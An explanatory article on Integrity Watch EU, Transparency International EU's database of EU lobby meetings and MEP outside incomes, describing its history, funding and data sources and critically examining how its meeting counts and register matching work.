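# Integrity Watch EU: Transparency International EU's lobbying database, its methods and its use in tracking technology companies

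## What Integrity Watch EU is and how it developed

Integrity Watch EU is a free website that gathers what European Union institutions publish about lobbying and their politicians' outside earnings. Visitors can look up which companies and campaign groups met a given European Commissioner, or what other paid work a member of the European Parliament does. Transparency International EU (TI EU), the Brussels office of the anti-corruption movement Transparency International, launched the site in October 2014 and still runs it.

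Most of the records concern the European Commission and the European Parliament. The Commission drafts EU laws and oversees how member states apply them. Each of its 27 Commissioners has a cabinet, a private office of political advisers. Each permanent department has a Director-General, its most senior civil servant, who heads it. Voters elect the Parliament's 720 members (MEPs) every five years. The Parliament amends the Commission's proposals and votes on them, as does the Council, where national governments sit.

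People who want to influence these laws appear on the Transparency Register, the EU's official list of lobby organisations, which the Commission and Parliament set up jointly in 2011. Each organisation fills in its own entry. The term "lobbyist" here covers charities, trade unions and universities as well as companies and trade associations. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted 17,269 registered organisations from 140 countries in April 2026.

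### The four sections of the site

Integrity Watch EU's home page opens on the *Commission Meetings* section. Each row gives a date, the official who hosted the meeting, that official's portfolio, the subject and the lobby organisation. Users can click on a chart or a name to narrow the list, for example from all meetings in a Commission's five-year term to those of one Commissioner with one company. The records cover three terms, starting with the Commission of Jean-Claude Juncker in late 2014. Each row is a meeting entry, which records one organisation's attendance at one published meeting, so a meeting with three organisations gives three entries. TI EU's articles usually call these entries "meetings", so their totals can exceed the number of meetings held.

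The EU lobbyists section presents the register itself, showing who each organisation is, whose interests it represents, how much it declares spending and which networks it belongs to. A third section lists lobby meetings that MEPs and their assistants have published. TI EU does not link these meetings to the register because Parliament's system does not link them. All three sections update daily.

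The fourth section, MEP incomes, is the oldest and updates monthly. It ranks MEPs by country, political group, number of outside activities and estimated annual income. Each MEP's entry lists what they declared, including the activity, the amount, how often they receive it, the nature of any non-monetary benefit, and holdings that might have public policy implications.

### The launch in 2014 and the MEP incomes section

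When the site launched on 13 October 2014, it contained only this fourth section. Valentina Pop (2014) covered the launch for the Brussels news site EUobserver, and Pressat's *398 MEPs earn up to €18m from side-jobs* (2014), the newswire copy of TI EU's announcement, gives the first findings. It reports that 398 MEPs (53%) had declared outside activities, which together earned them between €5.8 million and €18.3 million a year on top of their salaries. Twelve received more than €10,000 a month, one MEP listed 68 activities, and seven had handed in blank forms.

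The gap between €5.8 million and €18.3 million arose because MEPs declared their earnings on the forms by ticking a band, such as €1,001 to €5,000 a month. The top band began at €10,000 and had no upper limit, so the actual total could have exceeded €18.3 million. There was also no box for zero, so an MEP with an unpaid post had to tick "under €500" and explain in the text that it was unpaid.

In March 2015 the Daily Telegraph used the site for an article and claimed in its headline that one in five MEPs earned more than €12,000 a year from other work. Carl Dolan, then TI EU's director, objected in *Letter to the editor of the Telegraph* (Dolan, 2015) that the right share was 16%, and that the article had named as a high earner an MEP who had described all his activities as unpaid. He explained that the site ranked MEPs by the minimum of each income band because this was the most reliable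 figure available, and he called reporting the maximum as someone's income "quite simply, spin".

The declarations have since become more precise. The current tool shows amounts and payment periods, which TI EU converts into a yearly estimate. *New parliament, old habits* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2024) reports that 74% of MEPs declared at least one side activity in the forms they filed after the June 2024 elections. Close to a third had a paid one, and these paid activities were worth about €6.3 million a year in total. An MEP's salary is around €100,000. Of nearly 1,700 activities, 159 were with organisations on the Transparency Register, which lists bodies that lobby the EU.

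The move from 53% to 74% is not reliable evidence of a trend, because the forms changed in between and both figures include unpaid posts. Comparisons over shorter periods are also difficult. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov wrote that MEPs had declared more activities than at the end of the previous term, but only two months earlier TI EU had put the number in its database for that term at 1,822. The discrepancy may arise because that total included MEPs who had left during the term. Nobody verifies the entries. Parliament says it has no mandate to check them or ask for proof, and 23 MEPs with paid activities gave no amount.

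### Lobby meetings join the site in 2015

When the site opened, incomes were the only data of this kind that an EU institution offered, but that changed within weeks. EUbusiness' *Commission commits to enhanced transparency* (2014) reported that Commissioners, their cabinets and Directors-General would publish their meetings with lobbyists from 1 December 2014. (The background notes to TI EU's June 2015 press release give the start date as 1 December 2015, but this is a misprint, since the release covers meetings from December 2014 on.) The Commission put the records on its website but scattered them over more than 90 pages, so finding all of one company's meetings meant opening each page in turn.

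On 24 June 2015 TI EU added two lobbying tools that brought the pages together and, for the first time, linked the meetings to register data. This link made analysis possible because a meeting record identifies an organisation only by name, while the register adds its type and declared spending. Freund (2015) announced the first results in *Lobby meetings with EU policy-makers dominated by corporate interests*, and Transparency International's full press release of the same title describes them in detail.

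TI EU analysed 4,318 meetings from roughly the first six months of the new rule. More than 75% were with corporate lobbyists, 18% with non-governmental organisations (NGOs), 4% with think tanks and 2% with local authorities. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, had the most meetings with 42, followed by Google and the environmental group WWF with 29 each. About 80% of registered organisations had no reported meetings.

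TI EU classed 4,879 of the 7,908 organisations then on the register, or 62%, as lobbying for corporate interests. Corporate lobbyists were therefore over-represented in the meetings, at more than 75%, but by less than if the register had been evenly split between corporate and other lobbyists.

Daniel Freund, the TI EU officer in charge of the work, went further and saw "a strong link" between an organisation's spending and the number of meetings it got. But in the release's ranking of the most-met organisations, the European Chemical Industry Council, with a declared lobby budget of €10.1 million, and Airbus, with €400,000, each had 25 meetings. The ranking covers only the most-met organisations, so it cannot show whether the link holds across the whole register. Large spenders may well have had more meetings on average, but the release does not give the calculation that would show it.

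TI EU took the 80% of organisations without a published meeting as a sign of how little the Commission's rule covered, since it applied only to the top 1% of officials. This is plausible, because some of these organisations surely met lower-ranking officials, whose meetings went unpublished. But others may never have asked to see a Commissioner, or may have lobbied only Parliament, and the figure counts all of them together.

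### Later versions, 2019 to 2026

An older, undated description of the project by Transparency International EU mentions another dataset on officials who moved between the EU institutions and private employers. That dataset is no longer among the site's four sections. The same description credits the New York Times with the technology behind the site's charts.

The April 2019 redesign mostly made the site easier to use. Kergueno (2019), in *Welcome to the new EU Integrity Watch*, listed a new look, faster loading and a version for mobile phones. In June 2020 TI EU made a more substantive change by adding MEPs' meetings, after Parliament had begun to require some members to publish them. Kergueno (2020), in *MEPs have published over 8,000 lobby meetings*, found 8,310 meetings from 259 of the 704 MEPs.

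In 2022 the Commission started to publish records of its meetings as open data in a single machine-readable file, so TI EU no longer had to collect them from 90-odd web pages. TI EU rebuilt the Commission section of the database around the new file that July. By October 2024, the database held records of 52,206 Commission meetings from two terms and 64,151 Parliament meetings, according to *Integrity Watch EU at 10* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2024).

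The April 2025 version introduced automatic daily updates. It also covered about 1,100 more officials, because the Commission had extended its publication rule to management staff in December 2024. In *New data, more corporate access?*, Kergueno (2025) counted 5,813 meetings in the first months of the new Commission, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous one. More officials were reporting, so the increase does not show that lobbying more than doubled. Kergueno presented it as a measure of how much earlier analyses had missed.

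Most recently, on 29 May 2026, TI EU introduced the current EU lobbyists section. The platform had used the register since 2015, but the new section lets users explore the organisations directly, not only through their meetings. Companies and business associations made up 47% of the register and NGOs 27%. Only 500 organisations accounted for 47% of all Commission meetings since December 2024. NGOs took part in 16% of those meetings, close to the 18% in 2015, even though the data now cover a much larger group of officials.

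The meeting totals keep rising. In *Transparency Regulations and Ethical Lobbying in the EU*, a talk to lobbyists in June 2026, Kergueno (2026) put them at 30,000 Commission meetings and 67,000 Parliament meetings for the current terms alone.

### Funding, licence and sister sites

The site's early funding came from the Open Society Initiative for Europe, with a contribution from the King Baudouin Foundation, according to Transparency International EU's *Moonlighting in Brussels* (2018). The European Commission, which the site monitors, then helped fund a project called IW Europe through the EU's Internal Security Fund – Police, under its *Grant Agreement* (2018). Transparency International's Berlin secretariat coordinated the project, and TI EU and eight national chapters took part.

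The private foundations Adessium, KR and Waverly Street now co-fund the site. Transparency International EU's *Who supports us* lists the grants and gives the organisation's total budget for 2026 as around €1 million. The KR and Waverly Street grants are for work on EU climate policy, which may help explain why so many of TI EU's own analyses deal with that subject. The list also includes £92,221 from the Google Charitable Fund for ParliView, a separate project, and free advertising from Google, whose lobbying TI EU tracks. TI EU states in *Our accountability* that no donor has any say in its policies.

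TI EU publishes the data under the Open Database License, version 1.0. Anyone may copy and adapt the data if they credit the source and license any adapted database they publish under the same terms. TI EU asks users to confirm findings against the institutions' own websites and accepts no responsibility for errors in the original records.

Other countries have taken up the model. Transparency International Estonia's *Integrity Watch 3.0* describes an EU-funded expansion from 8 to 16 countries, which the movement completed in 2023. *Integrity Watch reaches the EU neighbourhood* (Jansen, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the platforms covered 18 countries, and new ones had opened for Kosovo, Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia, Serbia and Türkiye. The platforms share a name, but their data differ. For example, the catalogue on the Integrity Watch data hub includes a British site on ministers'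 meetings and a Hungarian one that links public contracts to the owners of the companies that won them.

### TI EU as data provider and campaigner

TI EU is openly an advocacy organisation. It has represented the wider Transparency International movement in Brussels since 2008, and its *Our mission* commits it to pressing for stronger anti-corruption laws and wider public access to information. Because this means trying to influence EU decisions, TI EU is itself on the Transparency Register and is among the lobby organisations listed on its own site.

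From the start, Transparency International EU has published Integrity Watch EU's findings together with demands. In the 2014 announcement, it asked Parliament for narrower income bands and an independent ethics committee. In the June 2015 release, it called for a mandatory register and a "legislative footprint", a public record of every lobby meeting and written submission behind a law.

TI EU credits its advocacy with many of the reforms that followed. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's anniversary article lists the publication of meetings by MEPs, the central open database of Commission meetings, better declarations of side incomes, stricter rules on the jobs Commissioners take after leaving office, and the Council's entry into the register. Kergueno also credits pressure from TI EU and its partners for the December 2024 extension to Commission managers.

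These are the organisation's own accounts of its success. TI EU had asked for several of the changes years before they came, but other factors also played a part, and it is hard to say how much the database contributed. Juncker had promised more openness about meetings before the site existed, and Parliament required all MEPs to publish their meetings only after Qatargate, the corruption scandal that broke there in 2022.

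The same few people fill both roles. Raphaël Kergueno and Ilaria Schmoland are the contacts for the site's data and also the first two names on *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a campaigning report on an EU law that cut companies' sustainability duties. The report warns of "policy capture", in which a narrow set of interests shapes a law, and relies on meeting counts from Integrity Watch EU as evidence. Anyone can check such counts against the official records, but the choices behind them call for more judgement, especially which organisations to group together as corporate and which officials to single out.

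## How Commission meetings and register entries enter the database

The duty to report a meeting lies with the Commission rather than the lobbyist. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) requires Commissioners to publish their own meetings and those of their cabinets, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) requires managers in the departments to publish theirs. The Commission adopted the two almost identically worded decisions on 4 December 2024, and they have applied since 1 January 2025. They replaced the two 2014 decisions that first made meetings public.

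### From one meeting to three entries

Suppose a head of unit, the lowest rank of manager these rules cover, agrees to meet a carmaker, a trade association and an environmental group on 3 March to discuss a draft law. The official first has to check that all three are on the Transparency Register, because managers may meet only registered organisations. The EU institutions call this rule conditionality.

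After the meeting, the official has two weeks, until 17 March, to publish the date, the place, the official's name and function, the names of the organisations, and the subject. Minutes are due by the same date. They repeat these details and add the main points participants raised, the positions they took and any conclusions. The 2024 decisions introduced the duty to publish minutes.

The record names the three organisations but not the people who spoke for them, so a reader cannot tell whether the carmaker sent its chief executive or a junior employee. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, raised this issue in a case about a 2024 meeting with the Tony Blair Institute. The Ombudsman suggested that when someone requests lobbyists' names, the Commission ask the lobbyists for consent to release them. The Commission declined, replying that its new rules bar it from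 publishing such names and that whatever a representative says in a meeting counts as the organisation's view.

The Commission publishes its meeting records on its website and as open data, and TI EU imports them into Integrity Watch EU. The records use each organisation's name as it appears in the register, so TI EU can match meetings to register entries. This is much harder to do for Parliament's meetings.

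Finally, the site splits the meeting into three entries, one per organisation. Kergueno explains that TI EU does this to measure each organisation's access to officials. The Integrity Watch EU table has no column for the place or the minutes, so readers have to check the Commission's own page to find out what the carmaker asked for.

Counts by official can overlap too. *Who has been lobbying the European Commission?* (Kergueno, 2022) reports 14,397 meetings since 2019, with 10,437 for cabinet members, 3,474 for Commissioners and 1,767 for Directors-General. The figures by rank add up to 15,678, probably because a meeting attended by officials of different ranks is counted once for each rank.

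Data for recent months are always incomplete, because officials have two weeks to publish their meetings and some publish later than the rules allow. For their October 2026 report, Kergueno and colleagues analysed Commission meetings up to 1 October and downloaded the data on 7 October, when officials still had time to publish meetings held after 23 September.

Finding all the meetings on one topic has also become harder. The Commission stopped assigning meetings to topic categories in 2024, so TI EU now searches the subject lines for keywords. Using this method, Kergueno found that at least a third of the meetings in the new Commission's first months concerned climate policy. He noted that the true share could be much higher, since keyword searches miss meetings with vague subject lines.

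### Which officials and meetings the rules cover

The disclosure duty, which already applied to Commissioners, cabinets and Directors-General, now also covers deputy Directors-General, directors and heads of unit. This added roughly 1,100 people. TI EU puts the new total at over 1,400, which implies that the old rules covered some 300 to 400. Staff below head of unit are still not covered.

In February 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, recommended that at least directors and more senior managers should meet only registered lobbyists. The Commission refused, calling its existing rules proportionate and efficient, but that December it went further than the auditors had asked. It attributes this extension of the rules to its President, who had announced it in the letters that set out each new Commissioner's tasks.

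The rules define a meeting as an encounter that either side organises to discuss EU policy or law. The 2014 version spoke of a "bilateral" encounter, but the Commission has dropped that word. The main exemptions are:

- spontaneous, private or social meetings;
- meetings with national, regional or local authorities, foreign governments, intergovernmental organisations and political parties;
- meetings with employers and trade unions as part of the EU's formal social dialogue, and with churches (but not with offices that churches set up to represent them to the EU);
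- meetings with individuals who act only for themselves;
- legal advice to clients, and submissions in legal or administrative proceedings or under an EU contract or grant;
- submissions of factual information, data or expertise that the Commission has directly and specifically requested.

Emails do not count as meetings. Under the old rules, at least, one-to-one telephone calls did not count either, but video and conference calls about policy did. The auditors recommended that the institutions also publish unscheduled meetings in which lobbying takes place. The Commission refused, saying it could not enforce such a duty.

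Most of these exemptions cover contacts that few people would call lobbying, or that nobody could reliably record. The exemption for requested information is more open to abuse, because the Commission itself makes the request that triggers it.

### Comparing one Commission with the next

The wider duty makes Commissions difficult to compare. In July 2022 TI EU counted 27,090 meetings for the Juncker Commission. In October 2024 it counted 52,206 for the Juncker Commission and Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission together, which leaves 25,116 for von der Leyen's. For her second Commission, Kergueno counted 27,523 between December 2024 and 27 April 2026, more in 17 months than in the whole previous term.

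The table compares these totals with the number of officials who had to report, using 400 for the old rules and 1,500 for the new ones.

| | December 2019 to October 2024 | December 2024 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 25,116 | 27,523 |
| Months | about 58 | about 17 |
| Entries per month | about 430 | about 1,620 |
| Officials covered | about 400 | about 1,500 |
| Entries per official per month | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |

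The almost fourfold rise in monthly entries is not evidence that the typical official now meets more lobbyists, because the number of officials also rose almost fourfold. If the true numbers of officials were nearer 300 and 1,400, entries per official fell from about 1.4 to 1.2 a month.

This rough calculation assumes that TI EU counted in the same way throughout. If the older totals counted each meeting once, however many organisations attended, the real increase in entries was smaller than fourfold. Officials also varied widely around the average. Thierry Breton, then a Commissioner, had hosted 955 meetings by July 2022, or about 30 a month.

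Access is just as uneven among lobbyists. The 500 organisations that account for 47% of the entries since December 2024 make up about 3% of the register. They average about 26 entries each, while the other registered organisations average less than one. Kergueno classed 84 of the 100 organisations with the most entries as representing corporate interests.

Part of this contrast comes from the growth of the register. In 2025, 4,112 organisations joined, which Kergueno attributes largely to new rules that make registration a condition for meetings and other activities. An organisation that registered for a single meeting with a head of unit adds one entry to the total and one name to the register, which makes the 500 look like a smaller elite. Kergueno says only hundreds joined each year for most of the past decade. That probably understates the earlier intake, since the Commission reported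 over 8,000 checks of new applications between 2021 and early 2024.

### What organisations declare in the register

Each organisation states its type, its mission, the EU laws it tries to influence, how many people work on this, its policy interests and its memberships. It must update the entry every year. The financial part depends on whose interests it says it represents, under rules that the Commission, Parliament and the Council agreed in 2021:

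- An organisation that represents itself or its members estimates its yearly lobbying costs.
- An intermediary, such as a consultancy, lists its clients and what each one paid.
- An organisation that represents no commercial interests gives its total budget and names its main funders.

A company's lobbying costs and a charity's total budget are therefore different quantities, and ranking the two together by size would be misleading.

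The European Court of Auditors tested the register in its audit covering 2019 to 2022. It searched the entries of all 12,653 organisations registered on 5 October 2022 for duplicates and missing data, and compared the EU grants they declared with payments in the Commission's accounting system. It also examined 100 organisations more closely, but it selected them for warning signs such as blank mandatory fields, so the error rate in this sample cannot be generalised to the whole register.

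The European Court of Auditors found five cases of duplicate registration, 27 entries without lobbying costs and 25 that did not state whose interests the organisation represented. Together these problems affect less than half a percent of the register.

The accuracy of the figures was a bigger problem. The auditors could compare declared EU grants with the Commission's accounts in 135 cases for 2021, and the two matched in only six. The accounts do not record what organisations spend on lobbying, so the auditors could not check those figures in the same way. The mismatch on grants is a good reason to treat declared lobby budgets with caution, though it does not prove that they are wrong.

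Some organisations had also avoided questions by how they described themselves. Sixteen intermediaries more than three years old had registered as newly formed, so they gave no figures for the last financial year. Of 3,529 organisations that called themselves NGOs or similar, 1,207 said they represented their own or their members' interests, so they did not have to name their funders. Some of these answers may be correct, since an NGO can represent its members, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone had systematically checked the older ones.

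The register's secretariat, which had about ten full-time-equivalent staff in 2022, checked roughly a third of the entries each year. Its main sanction is removal from the register, which can come with a ban of up to two years on registering again. Between 2019 and 2022 it removed an average of 990 organisations a year, nearly all because they had failed a quality check or missed an update. Only six removals followed a complaint and investigation, and only one of those organisations received a ban. The secretariat cannot impose fines because the register rests on an agreement between the institutions rather than a law. Germany, by contrast, can fine lobbyists up to €50,000 for deliberate violations of its register law.

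The Commission blamed the 2021 rules for most of the data faults. The European Commission's *EU Transparency Register*, its formal reply to the audit, explains that more than 11,000 organisations had to amend their entries by 30 April 2022, and that the secretariat could not check them systematically before then. This may well explain the blank fields, although the auditors took their data five months after the deadline. It explains the faults in the grant figures less well, because a new form should not change how much money an organisation received.

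The auditors timed their report for a review of the 2021 agreement, due by July 2025. The Commission accepted their recommendations to check every organisation at least once every three years and to compare declared grants with its accounts, with a target date of the end of 2025 for both. The Ombudsman had also pressed for verification. *The Transparency Register*, an article by the European consumer federation BEUC, reports a recommendation that the secretariat confirm information from independent or public sources where necessary.

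One weakness that particularly matters to users of Integrity Watch EU is that organisations choose their own category, sometimes with surprising results. By April 2025 von der Leyen had published three meetings in her new term, and the only one with a self-declared NGO was with the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual gathering of business and political leaders in Davos.

Organisations may also give a subsidiary's address as their head office. Google appears in the register as Irish and the Chinese carmaker BYD as Dutch, while only six organisations give China as their base. Filtering by country therefore understates lobbying from outside the EU. To count organisations "linked to the US", as TI EU does in its October 2026 report, researchers have to judge for themselves who owns or funds each one.

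### The roundtable of 6 February 2025

That report, by Kergueno and colleagues, examines a large meeting that never entered the database. On 6 February 2025 the Commission held a closed roundtable on Omnibus I, its plan to require less sustainability reporting from companies and fewer checks for abuses in their supply chains. The roundtable replaced a public consultation. The Commission presented its proposal 20 days later, and the final law followed in February 2026.

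The official list for the roundtable has 110 participating organisations. According to Kergueno and colleagues, at least two-thirds represented business and 13 were self-declared NGOs. Twelve participants were not on the Transparency Register at the time, and one was listed only as a "grocery retail company". If the Commission had published the roundtable as an ordinary meeting, it could have produced 110 entries. Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner in charge of simplification, disclosed only 12 meetings between taking office in December 2024 and presenting the proposal.

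TI EU says the Commission used a loophole, and its method note points to the exemption for requested information, data or expertise. Where that exemption applies, officials do not have to publish the meeting, release minutes or restrict attendance to registered organisations. It is doubtful that the exemption covers this roundtable. The agenda included a possible lighter regime for "small mid-caps", companies just above the size limit for small businesses, according to press coverage carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission convenes roundtable with 58 corporations 10 civil society groups*. Participants discussing such a proposal are likely to give opinions as well as facts.

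The same coverage shows that the roundtable was not secret, since journalists had seen an agenda and a list of invited organisations beforehand. Afterwards, Agence Europe's *Interest representatives air grievances to European Commission over omnibus initiatives* reported that the Commission had not shared the list of participants. It quoted a trade union official's estimate that civil society and unions made up only about a fifth of those present, which is broadly consistent with the list that later emerged.

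TI EU obtained that list in July 2026, 17 months after the event and five months after its first request. Artibani (2026), writing for TI EU, requested the agenda and minutes on 10 February 2026. The Commission released them within two weeks but removed the participants' names without saying so. He appealed on 6 March and pointed out that the media had already published a version with the names. The Commission had until 30 March to answer the appeal, with a possible extension of 15 working days, so it answered at least two months late.

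Verstl (2026) reported for the German broadcaster ntv, in *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker*, that the Commission disputes TI EU's criticism. The Commission has described the roundtable as part of its "intense outreach to stakeholders". But in November 2025 the Ombudsman also criticised the opaque choice of participants and the small number of NGOs, and found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared Omnibus I.

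More meetings of this kind may follow. The Commission is revising its guidelines for preparing laws, and Kergueno and colleagues warn that the new version would set no transparency or registration requirements for such targeted consultations.

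## Why meetings with members of the European Parliament are harder to count

The Commission's meeting records come in one file and use the names in the Transparency Register. Parliament's records come from the individual web pages of some 700 MEPs, and each MEP's office decides how to fill them in. One record from the Danish MEP Per Clausen, about maintenance for tankers that carry Russian gas, gives the place, a committee code and the capacity in which he acted (ordinary member). It lists the other party, the German environmental group Urgewald, by its web address, "urgewald.de". MEPs can also add the number of a legislative procedure and link the organisation to its register entry, but many do neither.

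TI EU copies the records from the MEPs' pages into Integrity Watch EU. Parliament also runs a central search page with an export function. According to the *Methodology & caveats* of MP of the Week, an independent open-source project that ranks MEPs by their disclosures, each export stops at 1,000 rows, so the project has to download the term's records a short period at a time.

### Which meetings MEPs must publish

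On 31 January 2019, Parliament voted to require some members to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. The vote was 496 to 114, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament endorses rule on publication of meetings between MEPs and lobbyists*. From that July, the rule applied to committee chairs, to rapporteurs, who lead Parliament's work on a proposed law, and to shadow rapporteurs, who follow the law for the other political groups. They had to publish the meetings before the committee and plenary votes.

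The rules only encouraged other MEPs to publish their meetings. In its first analysis, in 2020, Transparency International EU found that MEPs had labelled 78% of the published meetings as voluntary. Among Green MEPs, 91% had published meetings, compared with 8% in the far-right Identity and Democracy group. By December 2022, 412 of 705 MEPs had published at least one, according to Transparency International Lithuania's *Almost half of Lithuania's MEPS announce their meetings with lobbyists* (2022).

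In December 2022, allegations emerged that Qatar had unlawfully influenced current and former MEPs, in what became known as Qatargate. The European Parliament revised its rules in September 2023 by 505 votes to 93, according to its *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*. Since 1 November 2023, all MEPs and their assistants have had to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists and with representatives of non-EU countries, including diplomats.

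MEPs may still meet lobbyists who are not on the register, although they must publish those meetings too. The rules say only that MEPs "should" meet registered ones. An unregistered company can therefore arrange to see the rapporteur who is amending a law that affects it. Parliament is stricter with managers in its own administration, such as heads of unit. Since 1 September 2025, a decision of the European Parliament (2025) has limited their scheduled meetings to registered lobbyists, with narrow exceptions. They must declare each meeting within 30 days.

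The word "scheduled" also excludes some contacts. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2024 that Parliament counts a meeting as scheduled if one side proposed it, the other accepted, and they set a date and time. An unplanned phone call does not qualify, nor does a chance conversation at a reception, even if it turns to a draft law.

### The first year under the wider duty

In *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, Porche (2025) reported for TI EU that MEPs published more than 30,000 meetings in the first year of the current term, 314% more than in a similar period of the previous one. He attributed the increase largely to the new rules.

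As with the Commission, a wider duty to publish can raise the count even if lobbying does not change. If MEPs held 40,000 meetings in each of two years but published 8,000 in the first and 33,000 in the second, the database would show a rise of more than 300%. Nobody knows what share of their meetings MEPs published in either period, so there is no way to tell how much of the 314% rise reflects more lobbying and how much reflects more disclosure. The earlier period also included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which probably reduced the number of meetings. Comparing two periods under the same rules would be fairer, though MEPs may also become more or less diligent about publishing over time.

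The total has since more than doubled. Kergueno counted 63,518 meetings on 27 April 2026, nearly as many as the 64,151 for the whole previous term. MP of the Week put the total at 65,238 on 8 June, and Kergueno put it at 67,000 in a talk that month.

These totals probably do not use the same unit as the Commission figures. MP of the Week counts each declaration once, however many organisations attended, and TI EU's similar totals suggest that it does the same for Parliament. For the Commission, TI EU counts one entry per organisation. When the consultancy EU Matrix counted MEP-organisation pairs instead for its *MEP Stakeholder Outreach Index*, almost 54,000 MEP declarations became more than 62,000 pairs, about 15% more.

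Porche also found 88 MEPs who had declared no meetings. He thought it more plausible that they had failed to declare meetings than that they had held none. That is a reasonable suspicion for most of them, but the records do not show whether any particular MEP held undeclared meetings. No oversight body actively polices the declarations, according to MP of the Week, and Porche considered the available penalties, such as reprimands, too weak. EU Matrix found meetings for 662 MEPs by February 2026, so some of the 88 may have started to declare since, though the 662 may include MEPs who joined or left during the term.

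Disclosure still varied widely between political groups. Every Green MEP had published meetings, while nearly 40% of MEPs who were non-aligned or in the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group had published none. Patriots for Europe, also on the far right, is the third-largest group in Parliament but accounted for only 4% of the meetings.

These gaps also distort the ranking of lobbyists. Porche found that 14 of the 20 organisations with the most meetings represented commercial interests, and that MEPs on the right tended to meet industry while those on the left met more civil society groups. If the MEPs who omit the most meetings are on the right, the published data probably understate industry's share.

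Even when a meeting is published, its listed subject may say little about its purpose. "Exchange of views" was among the most common subjects, followed by "exchange" in several languages. One meeting on the European Parliament's search page has the subject "Digital". Other meetings have precise subjects that an English keyword search would miss, such as Clausen's meeting on "undertrykkelse af fagforeninger i Belarus", Danish for the suppression of trade unions in Belarus.

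### One organisation under five names

Counting one organisation's meetings requires finding them all first. TI EU is a good test case because MEPs have recorded it under at least five names. Its official name on the register is "Transparency International liaison office to the EU". The table shows which of the five names two simple text searches would find.

| Name in the MEP's record | Search for the full official name | Search for "Transparency International" |
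|---|---|---|
| Transparency International liaison office to the EU | found | found |
| Transparency International EU | missed | found |
| Transparency International | missed | found |
| Transparency EU | missed | missed |
| TI Europe | missed | missed |

The shorter search finds more meetings, but these include meetings with the movement's Berlin secretariat and its national chapters, which are separate organisations. A record that says only "Transparency International" could refer to any of them.

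Searching by register number avoids this ambiguity because each registered organisation has its own number, whatever name the MEP used. But this works only if the MEP supplied the number, and the European Parliament warns on its search page that some records use free text or omit the number. Numbers can also change. The European Court of Auditors described a lobbyist that dropped off the register in May 2020 because it had missed its annual update. It registered again in June under a new number, so a search for that number would miss records that carry the old one.

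For records without a number, researchers can use fuzzy matching. A program scores how similar two names are, for instance by counting the letters that must change to turn one into the other, and accepts pairs above a chosen threshold. This works well for spelling mistakes. MP of the Week's *Daniel FREUND* shows that Freund, who ran TI EU's 2015 meeting analysis and is now an MEP, declared a June 2026 meeting with "Political Captial Hungary". A program would easily match this to "Political Capital", but it would have difficulty matching "TI Europe" to TI EU's official name, which shares few letters with it. A threshold low enough to accept that pair would also accept many wrong matches.

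Manual checking can handle such cases, because a person who knows Brussels will recognise "TI Europe", but it is slow. If half of the 63,518 meetings counted in April 2026 lacked a register link, checking each for one minute would take about 530 hours. Checking a single organisation is much more manageable, because a researcher can list its known names and abbreviations and read through the results. For the whole database, it makes sense to match register numbers first, then use fuzzy matching, and check only the doubtful pairs by hand.

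An organisation may be registered even if its number is missing from a meeting record. MP of the Week labels Freund's June meeting "not in register", but the label shows only that the record has no register link. Free-text entries therefore also make it hard to tell which lobbyists are unregistered, and publication by MEPs matters most for that group.

TI EU has published two figures on this problem, one counting meetings and the other counting MEPs. In June 2025 Porche reported that around half of meetings were free-text entries, with the name typed by hand. In May 2026 Kergueno wrote that slightly over half of MEPs used official register names. These figures can describe the same situation. If six MEPs use register names for all of their 20 meetings each, and four MEPs type the names for 30 meetings each, then 60% of the MEPs use register names but half of the 240 meetings are still free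 text. The two figures therefore do not show whether practice improved between 2025 and 2026.

Many MEPs link only some of their meetings to the register. The German Green MEP Kai Tegethoff had published 71 meetings by June 2026, and 49% of them had a register link, according to MP of the Week's *Kai TEGETHOFF* (2026). Kergueno's article does not define how many meetings an MEP must link to count as using links, so it is unclear whether Tegethoff would count.

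### Are the Parliament records linked to the register?

TI EU's descriptions seem to conflict on whether its data on MEP meetings is combined with the EU Transparency Register. According to Integrity Watch EU, it is not. In their October 2026 report, however, Kergueno and colleagues describe the database as a collection of Commission and Parliament meetings "cross-referenced with the EU Transparency Register".

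The second description fits the Commission section, where the link is automatic. It is at most partly true for Parliament, since Kergueno had written five months earlier that MEPs' records "cannot consistently be cross-referenced" with the register. The report classifies some MEP meetings by type of organisation and country, but it concentrates on one MEP, Jörgen Warborn, who led Parliament's work on the law in question. The team may have matched his meetings by hand or through the links he supplied. The safest assumption is that MEP records on the public site have no register data attached.

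In 2024, the auditors recommended that the register's website link lobbyists to their published meetings, including those with MEPs. This would help only if MEPs consistently identified the organisations they met.

### How researchers have used the records

Despite these problems, the data can support some research. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023), Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL looked for MEPs and lobby groups with similar views. They used language models to compare lobby groups' position papers with MEPs' speeches and amendments from the 2014–2019 term, and scored how similar each MEP's views were to each lobby group's.

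The team had no list of true links to check the scores against, so it used retweets between MEPs and lobby groups on Twitter, and meeting data from Integrity Watch, as substitutes. Fuzzy matching of the names in the meeting data to the register produced 1,365 links between 125 MEPs and 565 lobby groups, about 2% of the possible pairs among them.

The researchers then tested whether pairs that had met tended to score higher than pairs with no recorded meeting. They used a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with a recorded meeting outscores a randomly chosen pair without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best text comparison reached 0.78, but multiplying the MEP's number of amendments by the group's number of position papers, without considering what the texts said, reached 0.72. Much of the pattern therefore reflects active MEPs meeting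 active lobby groups, and similarity of views adds a modest amount.

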